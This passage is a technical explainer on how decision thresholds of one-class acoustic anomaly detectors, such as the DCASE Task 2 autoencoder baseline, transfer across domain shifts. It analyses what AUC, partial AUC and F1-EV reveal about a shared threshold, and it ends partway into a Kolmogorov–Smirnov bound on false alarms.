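# Threshold transfer of anomaly detectors under domain shift

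## One-class detectors, decision thresholds and domain shift

A one-class anomaly detector is a model fitted only to normal examples. It gives each new input an anomaly score, which rises as the input looks less like the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by an operator. Engineers use such detectors where faults are too rare and too varied to collect in advance, as with failing machines in a factory. The operator usually sets the threshold using recordings made under one set of conditions, but those conditions change. Threshold transfer means that a threshold set under one condition keeps its rates of false alarms and detections under another.

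A threshold set in one domain might not work in another. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (Kawaguchi, Imoto et al., 2021) describes a conveyor motor that turns at 300 to 400 rotations per minute in summer, when engineers record the training data, and at 100 to 200 in winter, when demand for the product drops. The training data don't include the sound of a healthy motor at 100 rotations per minute, so the detector may flag it, and an alarm in winter may not mean the same thing as an alarm in summer.

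DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a yearly research challenge in automatic sound analysis. Since 2020, its Task 2 has been to build detectors that learn only from normal machine sound and identify faulty machines. The organizers supply a baseline system simple enough to follow from recording to alarm.

### From a recording to a score

DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes the baseline, an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The program cuts a clip into 64-millisecond frames, each overlapping the previous one by half, and measures the energy of every frame in 128 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. It joins five consecutive frames into one vector of 5 × 128 = 640 numbers, covering about a fifth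 of a second. The network passes the vector through four layers of 128 units to a bottleneck of eight, then through four more layers of 128 back to 640. Training makes 100 passes over the normal clips, adjusting the weights to minimize the difference between input and output.

The anomaly score of a clip X is the same reconstruction error, averaged over the clip. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, write it as

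A(X) = (1 / DK) · Σₖ ‖ψₖ − r(ψₖ)‖²

where ψₖ is the k-th vector of the clip, r(ψₖ) is the network's reconstruction of it, D is 640 and K is the number of vectors, a little over 300 for a ten-second clip.

Kawaguchi and colleagues explicitly assume that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct sounds absent from its training data, so unknown faults should produce large errors. But the sound of a healthy motor at an unfamiliar speed is also absent from the training data, so it should produce a large error too. The score therefore measures how unfamiliar a sound is, and damage is only one possible cause of unfamiliarity.

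Averaging over the clip can also make a brief knock indistinguishable by score from a change in background noise. Suppose a clip has 300 vectors, each with an error of 1, and a knock multiplies the error by ten in ten of them. The total rises from 300 to 390, so the clip's score rises by 30%. A change in background noise that raises the error by 30% throughout the clip produces the same score.

### Alarms, false alarms and detections

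The decision rule, which Dohi, Imoto and colleagues (2022), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2*, share with the other editions of the task, is short: raise an alarm if A(x) > φ, where φ is a threshold fixed beforehand. Two rates describe how well it works. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of anomalies that do. In 2022 the development data held 100 normal and 100 anomalous test clips for each section, a section being the part of a machine type's data on which the organizers compute one set of results. With invented results, the count might look like this:

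| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clips | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Anomalous clips | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is 10% (10/100) and the detection rate is 76% (76/100). Raising φ lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so neither is very informative without the other.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high in practice. A microphone that records continuously in ten-second clips produces 360 clips an hour, so at that rate a healthy machine sets off about 36 alarms an hour. Kawaguchi and colleagues remark that nobody can trust a system that often gives false alarms. The challenge therefore scores teams partly by partial AUC, which measures performance at false-alarm rates of 10% and below.

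### Setting a threshold without any faults

Because the training data contains no anomalies, the engineer has to set φ from the normal scores and a chosen false alarm rate, rather than pick the φ that best divides normal from faulty. The DCASE baseline scores the normal training clips and fits a gamma distribution to those scores. This is a two-parameter, bell-like curve for positive numbers, with a longer tail on the right. The baseline then sets φ at the 90th percentile of the fitted curve, so one normal clip in ten should score above it.

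In an invented example, the scores of healthy clips follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is the 90th percentile, about 12.6. The knock and the noisier background each raised the score by 30%. An average clip with a knock in it therefore goes from 10 to 13 and correctly raises an alarm. But if the noise raises the scores of all healthy clips by 30%, their average is also 13, and the false-alarm rate goes from 10% to about 53% with the same threshold.

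The 10% target depends on the gamma curve matching the upper tail of the real scores and on new normal clips scoring like the training clips. The second requirement can fail even when the machine has not changed, because φ is set from the scores of the same clips the network was trained to reproduce. In DCASE's published 2026 results, the autoencoder baseline detected 100% of the faulty toothbrushes with a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 50%. Half of the test clips were normal, so every clip must have raised an alarm, including the normal clips recorded under the main training condition. A change of condition therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

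A change of condition adds a difficulty because few of the training clips come from the changed condition, called the target domain. Since 2022 each section has supplied 990 normal clips from the source domain and only 10 from the target domain. For this reason, *First-shot anomaly sound detection for machine condition monitoring* (Harada, Niizumi and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as one with highly unbalanced training data. Suppose 99 of the 990 source clips (10%) exceed the threshold φ. If none of the ten target clips exceeds it, the false-alarm rate over all 1,000 clips is 9.9%. If all ten exceed it, the rate is 10.9%. The overall rate therefore changes by only one percentage point when the target false-alarm rate goes from zero to 100%.

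A fitted curve depends on how extreme the scores are as well as how many there are, so the ten target clips affect the baseline's φ slightly more than this count suggests, but the effect is still small. Suppose the source scores still have a mean of 10 and a spread of 2, and the ten target clips score around 20 with the same spread. Fitting the gamma curve to the mean and variance of all 1,000 scores then moves φ from 12.6 to about 13.0, and practically every target clip would still raise an alarm. The threshold is in effect a source threshold, even though it is fitted to clips from both domains. The network was also trained on the ten target clips, so new target clips may well score even higher.

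### What counts as a change of condition

A domain is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as a machine speed, a microphone or the background noise of one factory. An attribute is a recorded property of a single input, such as the machine's running speed. A domain shift is a change of conditions that alters the data but is not itself an anomaly. Dohi and colleagues name four causes and explain for each why adapting the model to the new condition may be impractical. *MIMII DG* (Dohi, Nishida and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset built around such shifts for the same year's challenge, with five types of industrial machine and three kinds of shift for each. The table matches the four causes to examples from that dataset. The match for maintenance is loose, since the data contain different gearbox units rather than one unit before and after repair.

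| Cause of shift | Source condition | Target condition | Why the organizers prefer not to adapt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's operating conditions | Slide rail at five speeds, 300 to 1,100 mm/s | Eight other speeds, 100 to 1,300 mm/s | Engineers can detect the change, but it may recur too quickly |
| Environment | Noise from factories A and B | Noise from factory C | Many things affect background noise, so the change is hard to detect |
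| Maintenance or new parts | Gearbox units 05, 08 and 13 | Units 00, 02 and 11 | Engineers can detect the change, but adapting each time costs too much |
| Recording devices | Microphone positions A to D | Positions E to H | Engineers can detect the change, but there are many microphones, from different makers |

These shifts are more controlled than those in a working plant. The team recorded the machines in a soundproof room or an anechoic chamber, produced the faults by damaging machines or running them incorrectly, and mixed in factory noise afterwards. This control helps by making the cause of each shift certain.

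The slide rail's target domain consists of eight speeds, some between the source speeds (400 lies between 300 and 500) and some outside their range (100 and 1,300). A false-alarm rate for the whole target domain is therefore an average over conditions that may behave quite differently. Ten training clips can provide only one or two per speed if they cover all eight.

The boundary between a domain shift and an anomaly depends on a human decision about what counts as normal operation, not on physics. In one of the gearbox sections, the operating voltage ranges from 1.0 to 3.0 volts in the source domain and from 0.6 to 3.5 volts in the target domain, and all of these voltages count as normal. Yet the same dataset lists over-voltage as a gearbox fault. A detector that ignored the effects of voltage would be unaffected by the shift but would miss that fault.

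### Two ways a threshold fails to transfer

A shift can move the scores of normal and anomalous inputs by the same amount, which leaves the two groups as far apart as before but the threshold φ in the wrong place. It can also make the two groups overlap more, so that no value of φ separates them well. To see how the consequences differ, suppose that scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, that in the source domain normal clips have a mean score of 0 and anomalies a mean of 2, and that the engineer sets φ at 1.28 for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

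| Condition | Normal scores centre on | Anomalous scores centre on | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 0 | 2 | 10% | 76% |
| Both groups move up | 1 | 3 | 39% | 96% |
| Both groups move down | −1 | 1 | 1% | 39% |
| Groups run together | 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 22% |

If both groups have shifted up or down by one unit, moving φ by one unit in the same direction restores the original 10% false-alarm rate and 76% detection rate exactly. If the groups now overlap more, the engineer can recover a 76% detection rate only by accepting false alarms on 59% of normal clips. That case requires a better detector or more data from the new condition.

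The failures also differ in how easily an operator would notice them. When scores shift up, false alarms become so frequent that someone complains. When scores shift down, alarms become rare and the detector misses most faults. When the scores of healthy and faulty machines overlap more, the false-alarm rate does not change. Because faults are rare, nearly all alarms come from healthy machines, so the total number of alarms would barely change and the operator would have no sign that detection had fallen from 76% to 22%.

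Real shifts tend to combine the two. The review *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) uses the term domain mismatch when the scores of normal and anomalous clips are distributed differently in the two domains. It reports that these scores are usually less well separated in the target domain and that the best threshold also differs substantially from the source domain's. Both effects follow from the scarcity of target data. A network trained on very few winter recordings reconstructs winter sound badly whether or not the motor is healthy, so errors rise for all clips and reflect the damage less. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023) reports that the methods developed for the challenge's first edition, in 2020, fail to distinguish shifted normal sounds from anomalous ones.

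In *ToyADMOS2*, Harada, Niizumi and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a speed change on anomaly detection in toy cars. They trained the 2020 baseline autoencoder on 1,500 normal clips of one car model running at two speed levels, plus four normal clips from each of four shifted conditions. In one shifted condition only the speed differed; the car model, microphone type and background noise stayed the same. Without added noise, the AUC, which is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal clip, fell from 0.99 at the training speeds to 0.68 at the new ones. The test clips for each condition came from that condition alone, so shifting all scores by the same amount would not have changed the AUC. The drop therefore shows that the scores separated anomalies from normal clips less well, which no new threshold could fix. The result comes from one toy and a basic detector,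 but in that case an alarm at the new speed was much weaker evidence of damage than one at the training speeds.

### From two thresholds to one

The 2021 edition of the challenge, the first to include domain shift, told participants which domain each test clip came from, so each domain could have its own threshold. In the notation of Dohi and colleagues, source clips went to a detector with threshold φₛ, and target clips went to a detector with its own parameters and threshold φₜ. Participants had to adapt a source model to the target domain using three normal target clips, an approach known as domain adaptation.

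In 2022 the DCASE organizers stopped disclosing whether each test clip came from the source or target domain, and they allowed only one threshold for all domains. Handling a mixture of domains without these labels is called domain generalization. *Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring Applying Domain Generalization Techniques*, that year's task page, warns that models trained on source data "can easily cause false positives" on shifted sound. Nishida and colleagues confirm that the rule has remained through the 2026 edition.

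Under two thresholds, the detector did not have to score a healthy motor in winter below a faulty motor in summer. The new rule uses a single threshold φ, so the healthy winter motor must score below φ and the faulty summer motor above it, even though the winter sound may be the less familiar of the two.

Dohi and colleagues justify the change by questioning two assumptions behind the 2021 task. The first is that every shift has already been detected, so the domain of each clip is known. In practice, a machine's background sound depends on what is running around it, and it can be difficult to work out why a recording has changed. The second is that shifts are rare enough for engineers to adapt the model after each one, which is not feasible when a machine's operating conditions change within a short time.

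These reasons do not apply equally to all four causes of shift. The organizers describe only environmental shifts as hard to detect. A plant generally knows a machine's speed setting, its maintenance dates and which microphone made a recording. For those three causes, the argument rests on the effort of adapting a model, but moving a threshold takes far less effort than retraining a network. It does require enough normal recordings from the new condition to locate a 90th percentile. With ten clips, the estimate depends on only the top one or two scores. A plant that can collect a few hundred normal clips after each change of microphone needs a single threshold much less than one whose motor changes speed every few minutes.

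A system can infer a clip's domain even when the domain label is withheld. In the second mode of the baseline introduced by Harada and colleagues, the program measures each reconstruction error against the typical pattern of errors on source clips and against the pattern on target clips, then uses the smaller value as the score. A target clip can therefore get a low score if its error resembles those of other target clips.

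DCASE also forbids participants from using other test clips to judge any one clip, so they cannot adjust φ until a plausible share of the test set raises an alarm. Each team submits a normal-or-anomalous verdict for every clip along with its score, because a real application needs a threshold. The verdicts do not affect the ranking, because the organizers do not want to encourage teams to tune thresholds to the test set. The ranking uses only AUC and partial AUC, neither of which requires a value for φ.

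## What AUC and partial AUC reveal about a shared threshold

AUC and partial AUC need no threshold, even when they are used to rank detectors on a task that requires a single one. An AUC can still show that a threshold fails to transfer, but only if it compares clips from different domains. An AUC computed within one domain cannot, because it depends only on how that domain's clips rank against each other, and shifting all their scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

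### AUC as a comparison of pairs

As the threshold φ falls from above every score to below every score, the detector goes from raising no alarms to raising an alarm for every clip. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each value of φ, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

The same area is also an average over clips. Each time φ drops past the score of a normal clip, the curve moves right by 1/N⁻, where N⁻ is the number of normal clips. The height of the curve at that moment is the share of anomalies that outscore the clip. The area is therefore the average of that share over all normal clips, which equals the share of normal–anomalous pairs in which the anomaly has the higher score:

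AUC = (1 / N⁻N⁺) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(A(xⱼ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻))

The sums run over every normal clip xᵢ⁻ and every anomalous clip xⱼ⁺, and N⁺ is the number of anomalous clips. H is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure.

If three healthy clips score 1, 2 and 4 and two faulty clips score 3 and 5, there are six pairs of one healthy and one faulty clip. The faulty clip scores higher in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding 10 to all five scores, doubling them or taking their logarithms doesn't change the order within any pair, so the AUC stays at 0.83.

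If a shift raises every score in a domain by the same amount, the AUC within that domain does not change. For example, if all of a motor's winter scores rose by 100, every healthy winter clip could exceed the summer threshold, but the winter AUC would stay the same. A steady AUC within each domain is therefore no evidence that a threshold transfers.

### A shift that leaves both AUCs at 0.92

The rest of this section uses one invented example with four groups of scores, all Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

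| | Normal scores centre on | Anomalous scores centre on |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 0 | 2 |
| Target domain | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The difference between the scores of a random anomaly and a random normal clip is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore G((μ⁺ − μ⁻)/√2), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean scores of anomalies and normal clips, and G(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. The shift adds 1.5 to every score in the target domain, which leaves the means 2 apart, as in the source domain, so the AUC within each domain is G(1.41) = 0.92.

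An operator who looks only at these two numbers would conclude that the detector works equally well in both conditions. That is correct if the operator sets a new threshold for each condition. With a shared threshold it is badly wrong:

| Threshold | False alarms, source | False alarms, target | Detections, source | Detections, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645, for 5% false alarms in the source | 5% | 44% | 64% | 97% |
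| 2.37, for 10% false alarms over both domains | 0.9% | 19% | 35% | 87% |
| Separate: 1.28 in the source, 2.78 in the target | 10% | 10% | 76% | 76% |

The threshold that gives 5% false alarms in the source domain gives 44% in the target domain. At 360 clips an hour, that is about 160 false alarms an hour.

When the threshold is raised until the combined false-alarm rate over both domains is 10%, the target domain still produces almost all the false alarms, and the detector now misses nearly two thirds of source faults. Averaged over the two domains, it detects 61% of faults, compared with 76% for separate thresholds at the same overall false-alarm rate.

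The two ROC curves are identical because a ROC curve does not show which threshold produced each point. The point with a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to φ = 1.28 on the source curve and φ = 2.78 on the target curve.

### Normal clips from one domain against anomalies from another

The offset does show up in the AUC when the normal clips and anomalies come from different domains. With two domains there are four possible AUCs, one for each choice of domain for the normal clips and for the anomalies.

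| | Source anomalies (mean 2) | Target anomalies (mean 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Source normal clips (mean 0) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Target normal clips (mean 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The 0.92s on the diagonal are the AUCs within each domain. The 0.64 means that in 36% of pairs, a healthy machine in the target condition scores higher than a faulty one in the source condition. No shared threshold can classify both machines in such a pair correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the fault also raises an alarm on the healthy machine. Target scores are higher whether or not the machine is faulty, which explains both the 0.64 and the 0.99 in the opposite corner.

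Researchers who study classifier bias use the same decomposition, with demographic subgroups in place of domains. A low off-diagonal value then means that the classifier often ranks negatives from one subgroup above positives from another, even if it ranks cases well within each subgroup.

An engineer can also look for an offset without any faulty clips, by comparing normal clips from the two domains. In the example, a random normal target clip outscores a random normal source clip with probability G(1.5/√2) = 0.86, whereas identical score distributions would give 0.5. A value of 0.5 does not guarantee that the false-alarm rate transfers, because the threshold depends on the upper tail of the normal scores and the comparison mostly reflects the middle. If the target's normal scores still centred on 0 but had a standard deviation of 2, the comparison would give exactly 0.5, but the source's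 5% threshold would raise false alarms on 21% of normal target clips.

### How DCASE computes an AUC for each domain

DCASE publishes two AUCs for each machine, one labelled "source" and one labelled "target", but neither is an AUC inside a domain. In the formula that Dohi and colleagues print for the 2022 edition, and that Nishida and colleagues keep for 2026, the normal clips come from domain d alone and the anomalies come from both domains:

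AUC_d = (1 / N_d⁻N⁺) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(A(xⱼ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻))

Here N_d⁻ is the number of normal test clips in domain d and N⁺ is the number of anomalous test clips in the whole section. In the MIMII DG dataset paper, Dohi and colleagues explain that the metric should use data from both domains because the detector should work with the same threshold regardless of the domain.

The test set has 50 normal and 50 anomalous clips from each domain, so each published AUC is the average of one row of the two-by-two table. In the example, the source AUC is (0.92 + 0.99)/2 = 0.96 and the target AUC is (0.64 + 0.92)/2 = 0.78. This gap comes entirely from the offset, since the detector separates faulty from healthy clips equally well in both domains. The next table shows how the published figures change as the offset grows.

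| Offset of target scores | AUC inside each domain | DCASE source AUC | DCASE target AUC | AUC over both domains | Target false alarms at the source's 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 91% |
| Very large | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 100% |

The DCASE target AUC therefore partly measures transfer, and a steep fall is a warning that a shared threshold may not work. The source AUC rises slightly as transfer gets worse, because target anomalies become easier to tell from source normal clips. A high source AUC on its own can be a by-product of the mismatch between domains.

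A low target AUC can also have more than one cause. Suppose that in the target domain only the normal scores rise, from 0 to 0.91, while anomalies from both domains stay centred on 2. The target AUC is again 0.78, but a new threshold would not restore the old performance. At 10% false alarms in the target domain, it would detect 42% of faults, compared with 76% in the original example. The source AUC is slightly lower here (0.92 against 0.96), but with only 50 normal clips in each domain, chance could easily hide a gap that small. Publishing all four cells would separate the two cases much more clearly.

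#### The average over both domains

An AUC can also pool the normal clips and anomalies of both domains. When the domains have equally many normal clips, this pooled AUC is the mean of the two domain AUCs. Dohi and colleagues mistakenly call it the sum in the 2022 task description. In the example the sum would be 1.74, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Each domain's formula divides by its 50 normal clips, while the pooled formula divides by all 100, so each domain contributes half of its AUC.

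The published figures confirm this. For the toy car in the 2026 development data, Nishida and colleagues report a source AUC of 75.62% and a target AUC of 37.87% for the autoencoder baseline. The mean of the two is 56.745%, and the DCASE results page lists a single AUC of 56.75%. The listed AUC also matches the mean for the other six machines in the development data.

The 37.87% is more informative about transfer than the 56.75%. Because it is below 50%, a healthy toy car in the target domain usually scores higher than a faulty one drawn at random from both domains. The 37.87% is the average of two cells, which compare target normal clips with target anomalies and with source anomalies, so the cells add up to 0.757. If the detector does no worse than chance within the target domain, the first cell is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.26. In that case, the healthy target car scores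 higher than the faulty source car in at least 74% of pairs.

A Gaussian model like the one above, with equal separation in both domains, gives a rough estimate of the offset. It reproduces 75.62% and 37.87% if the AUC within each domain is about 0.59 and target scores are about 1.7 standard deviations higher than source scores. Other combinations would fit too, since two published numbers cannot determine four cells. If this fit is right, the baseline is a weak detector of faulty toy cars even in the source condition, and the 75.62% is high largely because the shift raises the scores of target anomalies.

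### Partial AUC and the ten highest-scoring normal clips

The AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates of 60% or 90% that no factory would tolerate. The partial AUC (pAUC) covers only the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate lies between 0 and p, and DCASE sets p to 0.1. The formula is the same double sum with fewer normal clips:

pAUC = (1 / ⌊pN⁻⌋N⁺) · Σᵢ Σⱼ H(A(xⱼ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻))

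The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down, and i now runs only over the ⌊pN⁻⌋ highest-scoring normal clips. With 100 normal clips, that is ten clips, and with 100 anomalies the pAUC uses 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Each of the ten clips appears in a tenth of those 1,000 pairs, so one normal clip with a passing lorry in the background can change the pAUC noticeably.

The official score uses a separate AUC for each domain but a single pAUC for the whole section, which Dohi and colleagues explain is necessary when a task has one threshold. In the example, false-alarm rates of up to 10% inside each domain correspond to thresholds above 1.28 in the source and above 2.78 in the target. Averaging the two pAUCs would therefore reward a detector for doing well at different thresholds in each domain. When both domains are pooled, the same range of false-alarm rates corresponds to thresholds above 2.37 for every clip.

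Under domain mismatch, the ten highest-scoring normal clips come mostly from one domain. At the threshold of 2.37, an expected 9.6 come from the target and 0.4 from the source. The pAUC then measures how often anomalies outscore the highest-scoring normal clips of the target domain, and the source's normal clips hardly affect it. In the example, the formula gives 0.46, so the detection rate averages 46% over overall false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Without the offset, it would average 59%.

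The overall false-alarm rate depends on how much of the data comes from each domain, and DCASE chose an equal split. If a machine instead spends 90% of its time in the source condition, the threshold for 10% false alarms overall is about 1.57, which gives 6% false alarms in the source and 47% in the target. At 99 to 1, the ratio in the DCASE training data, the target rate is about 58%. The same detector can therefore have an overall rate of 10% with a target rate of 19% (at the equal split), 47% or 58%.

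#### Why published pAUC values sit near 50%

For a detector that assigns scores at random, the formula gives about 5%, because an anomaly outscores a clip from the highest-scoring tenth of normal clips only about one time in twenty. Yet published values rarely fall below 50%. The toy-car baseline, for instance, has a pAUC of 54.03%. Under the printed formula, this would mean the detector catches more than half of the faults at very low false-alarm rates, which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 56.75%.

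The explanation is a rescaling that the formula omits. If a is the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and p, the rescaled value is

½ · (1 + (a − p²/2) / (p − p²/2))

Here p²/2 is the area that random scores produce, and p is the largest possible area. After standardization, random scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1, as with an ordinary AUC. According to its documentation, *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* in the Python library scikit-learn returns this standardized version when the user sets a maximum false-alarm rate. The documentation cites a 1989 article by McClish on analyzing a portion of the ROC curve for the method. *DCASE Task 2*, an independent program for the 2023 edition, computes its pAUC with that function and a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.1.

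The official figures have the arithmetic signature of the same step. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous clips, if the anomaly wins c of the 1,000 pairs, the rescaled value is 0.5 + (c − 50)/1900. In percent, every possible value is then 50 plus or minus a whole number of nineteenths. The instructions for the organizers' baseline program, *dcase2023_task2_baseline_ae*, show a sample pAUC of 0.5063157894736842, which is 0.5 + 12/1900. On the 2026 results page, one team's values of 55.21, 54.84 and 57.42 are 50 plus 99, 92 and 141 nineteenths. So the rescaling is almost certain, and it changes how to read the numbers:

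| Published pAUC | Average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 10% |
|---|---|
| 47.4% (lowest possible) | 0% |
| 50% (random scores) | 5% |
| 54.03% (toy car, 2026 baseline) | 13% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% |

The toy-car baseline thus detects about 13% of faults on average in the range that matters to a factory, against 5% for guessing. On the published scale, a rise in pAUC from 50% to 60% corresponds to almost five times as many detections. In the running example, the offset lowers pAUC on the same scale from 0.79 to 0.71.

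### The official score

DCASE ranks teams by the harmonic mean of the source AUC, the target AUC and the pAUC over all machine types and sections. The harmonic mean of n numbers is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low values pull it down more than they do an ordinary mean. For the toy-car baseline, the harmonic mean of 75.62, 37.87 and 54.03 is 51.6, while the ordinary mean is 55.8. Raising a poor target AUC therefore improves a team's score more than adding the same number of points to a good source AUC, which suits a task about transfer.

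In the running example, the official score would be 0.87 without an offset, and an offset of 1.5 lowers it to 0.80. A weaker detector with no offset can have the same score. If its anomalies lie 1.57 above normal clips in both domains, its AUC is 0.87 everywhere, its pAUC is about 0.70 and its score is 0.80. At the threshold that gives 5% false alarms in the source domain, the weaker detector also has 5% false alarms in the target domain and detects 47% of faults in each. The stronger one detects more faults in both domains but has 44% false alarms in the target domain. Which detector a plant should prefer depends on how much harm false alarms do and whether the plant can reset the threshold, and the score reflects neither.

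### No threshold and no false-alarm rate

Neither AUC nor partial AUC gives a value for the threshold φ, so a team can rank well with a threshold that is useless in practice. In 2026, the team DCASE lists as Xia_NEU had an AUC of 86.85% on the blower dust collector, but in its submitted decisions it marked every test clip from all five evaluation machines as anomalous.

By contrast, the sample output in the baseline's instructions has a source AUC of 0.88 but a detection rate of zero in both domains. The same page records a correction to how the program models the distribution of anomaly scores. According to the release note, "Decision threshold has changed, but AUC, pAUC, etc. have not changed." The error in the earlier version therefore affected the threshold but not the ranking.

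Neither metric gives the false-alarm rate in each domain, which an operator needs to know before using a threshold in a new condition. However, the baseline program prints precision and detection rate by domain, and readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from these. When a domain has equally many normal and anomalous test clips, precision is D/(D + F), where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, so F = D · (1/precision − 1). For instance, a detection rate of 97% with a precision of 69% implies a false-alarm rate of about 44%, as in the target domain of the example. The calculation fails when there are no detections, because precision is then zero for any nonzero F.

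### F1-EV, an average over possible thresholds

Wilkinghoff and Imoto (2023), in *F1-EV Score*, propose a measure that also reflects how hard it is to find a good threshold. They note that detectors with a perfect AUC of 1 can differ widely in this respect. Almost any reasonable estimate of φ will work if a wide gap separates the highest normal score from the lowest anomalous one, but if the two groups just touch, only one value of φ separates them, and an engineer who estimates φ from normal clips will almost certainly miss it.

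Their measure builds on the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate at a given threshold. F1-EV, where EV stands for expected value, is the average F1 score over all thresholds between the lowest and the highest test score:

F1-EV = Σₙ F1(φₙ) · (φₙ₊₁ − φₙ) / (φ_N − φ₁)

The φₙ are the N test scores in ascending order. The F1 score can change only when the threshold φ passes one of them, so the sum weights each F1 value in proportion to the width of the interval over which it holds. The sum is the average F1 score for a threshold picked uniformly at random from the range.

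Two detectors both score their normal clips 1 and 2. The first scores its two anomalies 9 and 10, and the second scores them 3 and 10, so both have an AUC of 1. For either detector, a threshold between 1 and 2 gives one false alarm and an F1 score of 0.8. A threshold between the normal and anomalous scores, which is 2 to 9 for the first detector and 2 to 3 for the second, gives an F1 score of 1. A threshold between the two anomalies misses one of them and gives 0.67.

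| Detector | F1 = 0.8 | F1 = 1 | F1 = 0.67 | F1-EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies at 9 and 10 | from 1 to 2 | from 2 to 9 | from 9 to 10 | 0.94 |
| Anomalies at 3 and 10 | from 1 to 2 | from 2 to 3 | from 3 to 10 | 0.72 |

The second detector has a lower F1-EV partly because the anomaly at 10 stretches the range of thresholds. An engineer who had seen normal scores of 1 and 2 would not set φ at 8. Wilkinghoff and Imoto therefore also define a bounded version, which averages only over thresholds from μ − ασ to φ_opt + ασ. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal test scores, φ_opt is the threshold with the best F1 score on the test data, and α is a constant they set to 0.2. With these bounds, the two detectors get 0.97 and 0.90.

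The measure was tested on the systems that teams submitted to the 2023 challenge, excluding those with an F1 score of zero. Each measure was correlated with the AUC, the F1 score at the team's own threshold and the F1 score at the best possible threshold.

| Measure | Correlation with AUC | With F1 at the submitted threshold | With F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
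| F1-EV without bounds | 0.199 | 0.380 | 0.306 |
| Bounded F1-EV | 0.748 | 0.696 | 0.732 |

The AUC predicts only moderately well how good a team's verdicts are. The unbounded F1-EV does worse, and the bounded version does better than both. Some of the bounded version's advantage in the last column is built in, because the best threshold on the test data also determines the upper bound of the average. The 0.696 is better evidence, since the teams chose those thresholds without the test labels.

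Bounded F1-EV has limits as a measure of transfer. It assumes that every threshold within the bounds is equally likely, but thresholds that engineers estimate from normal scores will cluster, and Wilkinghoff and Imoto suggest trying other distributions. They also set α by hand, and found that other values change the correlation with the submitted verdicts little, but that the correlation with the AUC drops as α grows beyond 0.2.

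The bounds also depend on normal training and test scores following the same distribution, an assumption that domain shift violates. In the running example, thresholds set on source clips lie near 1.3 to 1.6, which falls within the measure's bounds of 0.5 and 1.6. But the measure also averages in thresholds near 0.5, which nobody aiming for 10% false alarms would choose.

The F1 score responds weakly to a threshold mismatch. For large samples with equal numbers of clips in all four groups, the offset of 1.5 lowers the bounded F1-EV only from 0.82 to 0.78, while the false-alarm rate in the target domain rises from 5% to 44% at the source's threshold. Even a detector that raises an alarm on every clip of a balanced test set has an F1 score of two thirds, because its precision is 50% and its detection rate is 100%.

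Wilkinghoff and Imoto noticed a band of submissions with F1 scores of about two thirds but AUCs from 0.4 to 0.9. They attribute it to thresholds that suit one domain and fail in the other. This explanation fits if the threshold is perfect in one domain and no clip in the other triggers an alarm, because precision is then 100%, the detection rate is 50% and F1 is two thirds. But if every clip in the second domain triggers an alarm, precision is 67%, the detection rate is 100% and F1 is 0.8. A detector that flags every clip in both domains also has an F1 of two thirds, so the band probably includes some submissions whose thresholds failed to transfer and others whose thresholds were too low in both domains.

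Like the AUC and pAUC, F1-EV requires labelled anomalies. A benchmark can include these, but an engineer who has just moved a microphone has at most some recordings of a healthy machine and cannot compute any of the three metrics.

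## What can be guaranteed about false alarms in a new condition

After moving a microphone, an engineer can still record the healthy machine, even if only for a few minutes. In principle, those recordings are enough to control the false-alarm rate, which depends only on the scores of normal inputs. The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of recordings and on what the engineer assumes about the change. The detection rate has no comparable guarantee because it depends on faults nobody has recorded.

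### The largest possible gap between two conditions

Let F_S(φ) be the share of normal source scores at or below the threshold φ, and F_T(φ) the same share in the target domain. The two false-alarm rates are 1 − F_S(φ) and 1 − F_T(φ), so they differ by |F_S(φ) − F_T(φ)|. The largest value of this difference over all φ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the widest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. For any threshold, therefore,

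target false-alarm rate ≤ source false-alarm rate + KS distance

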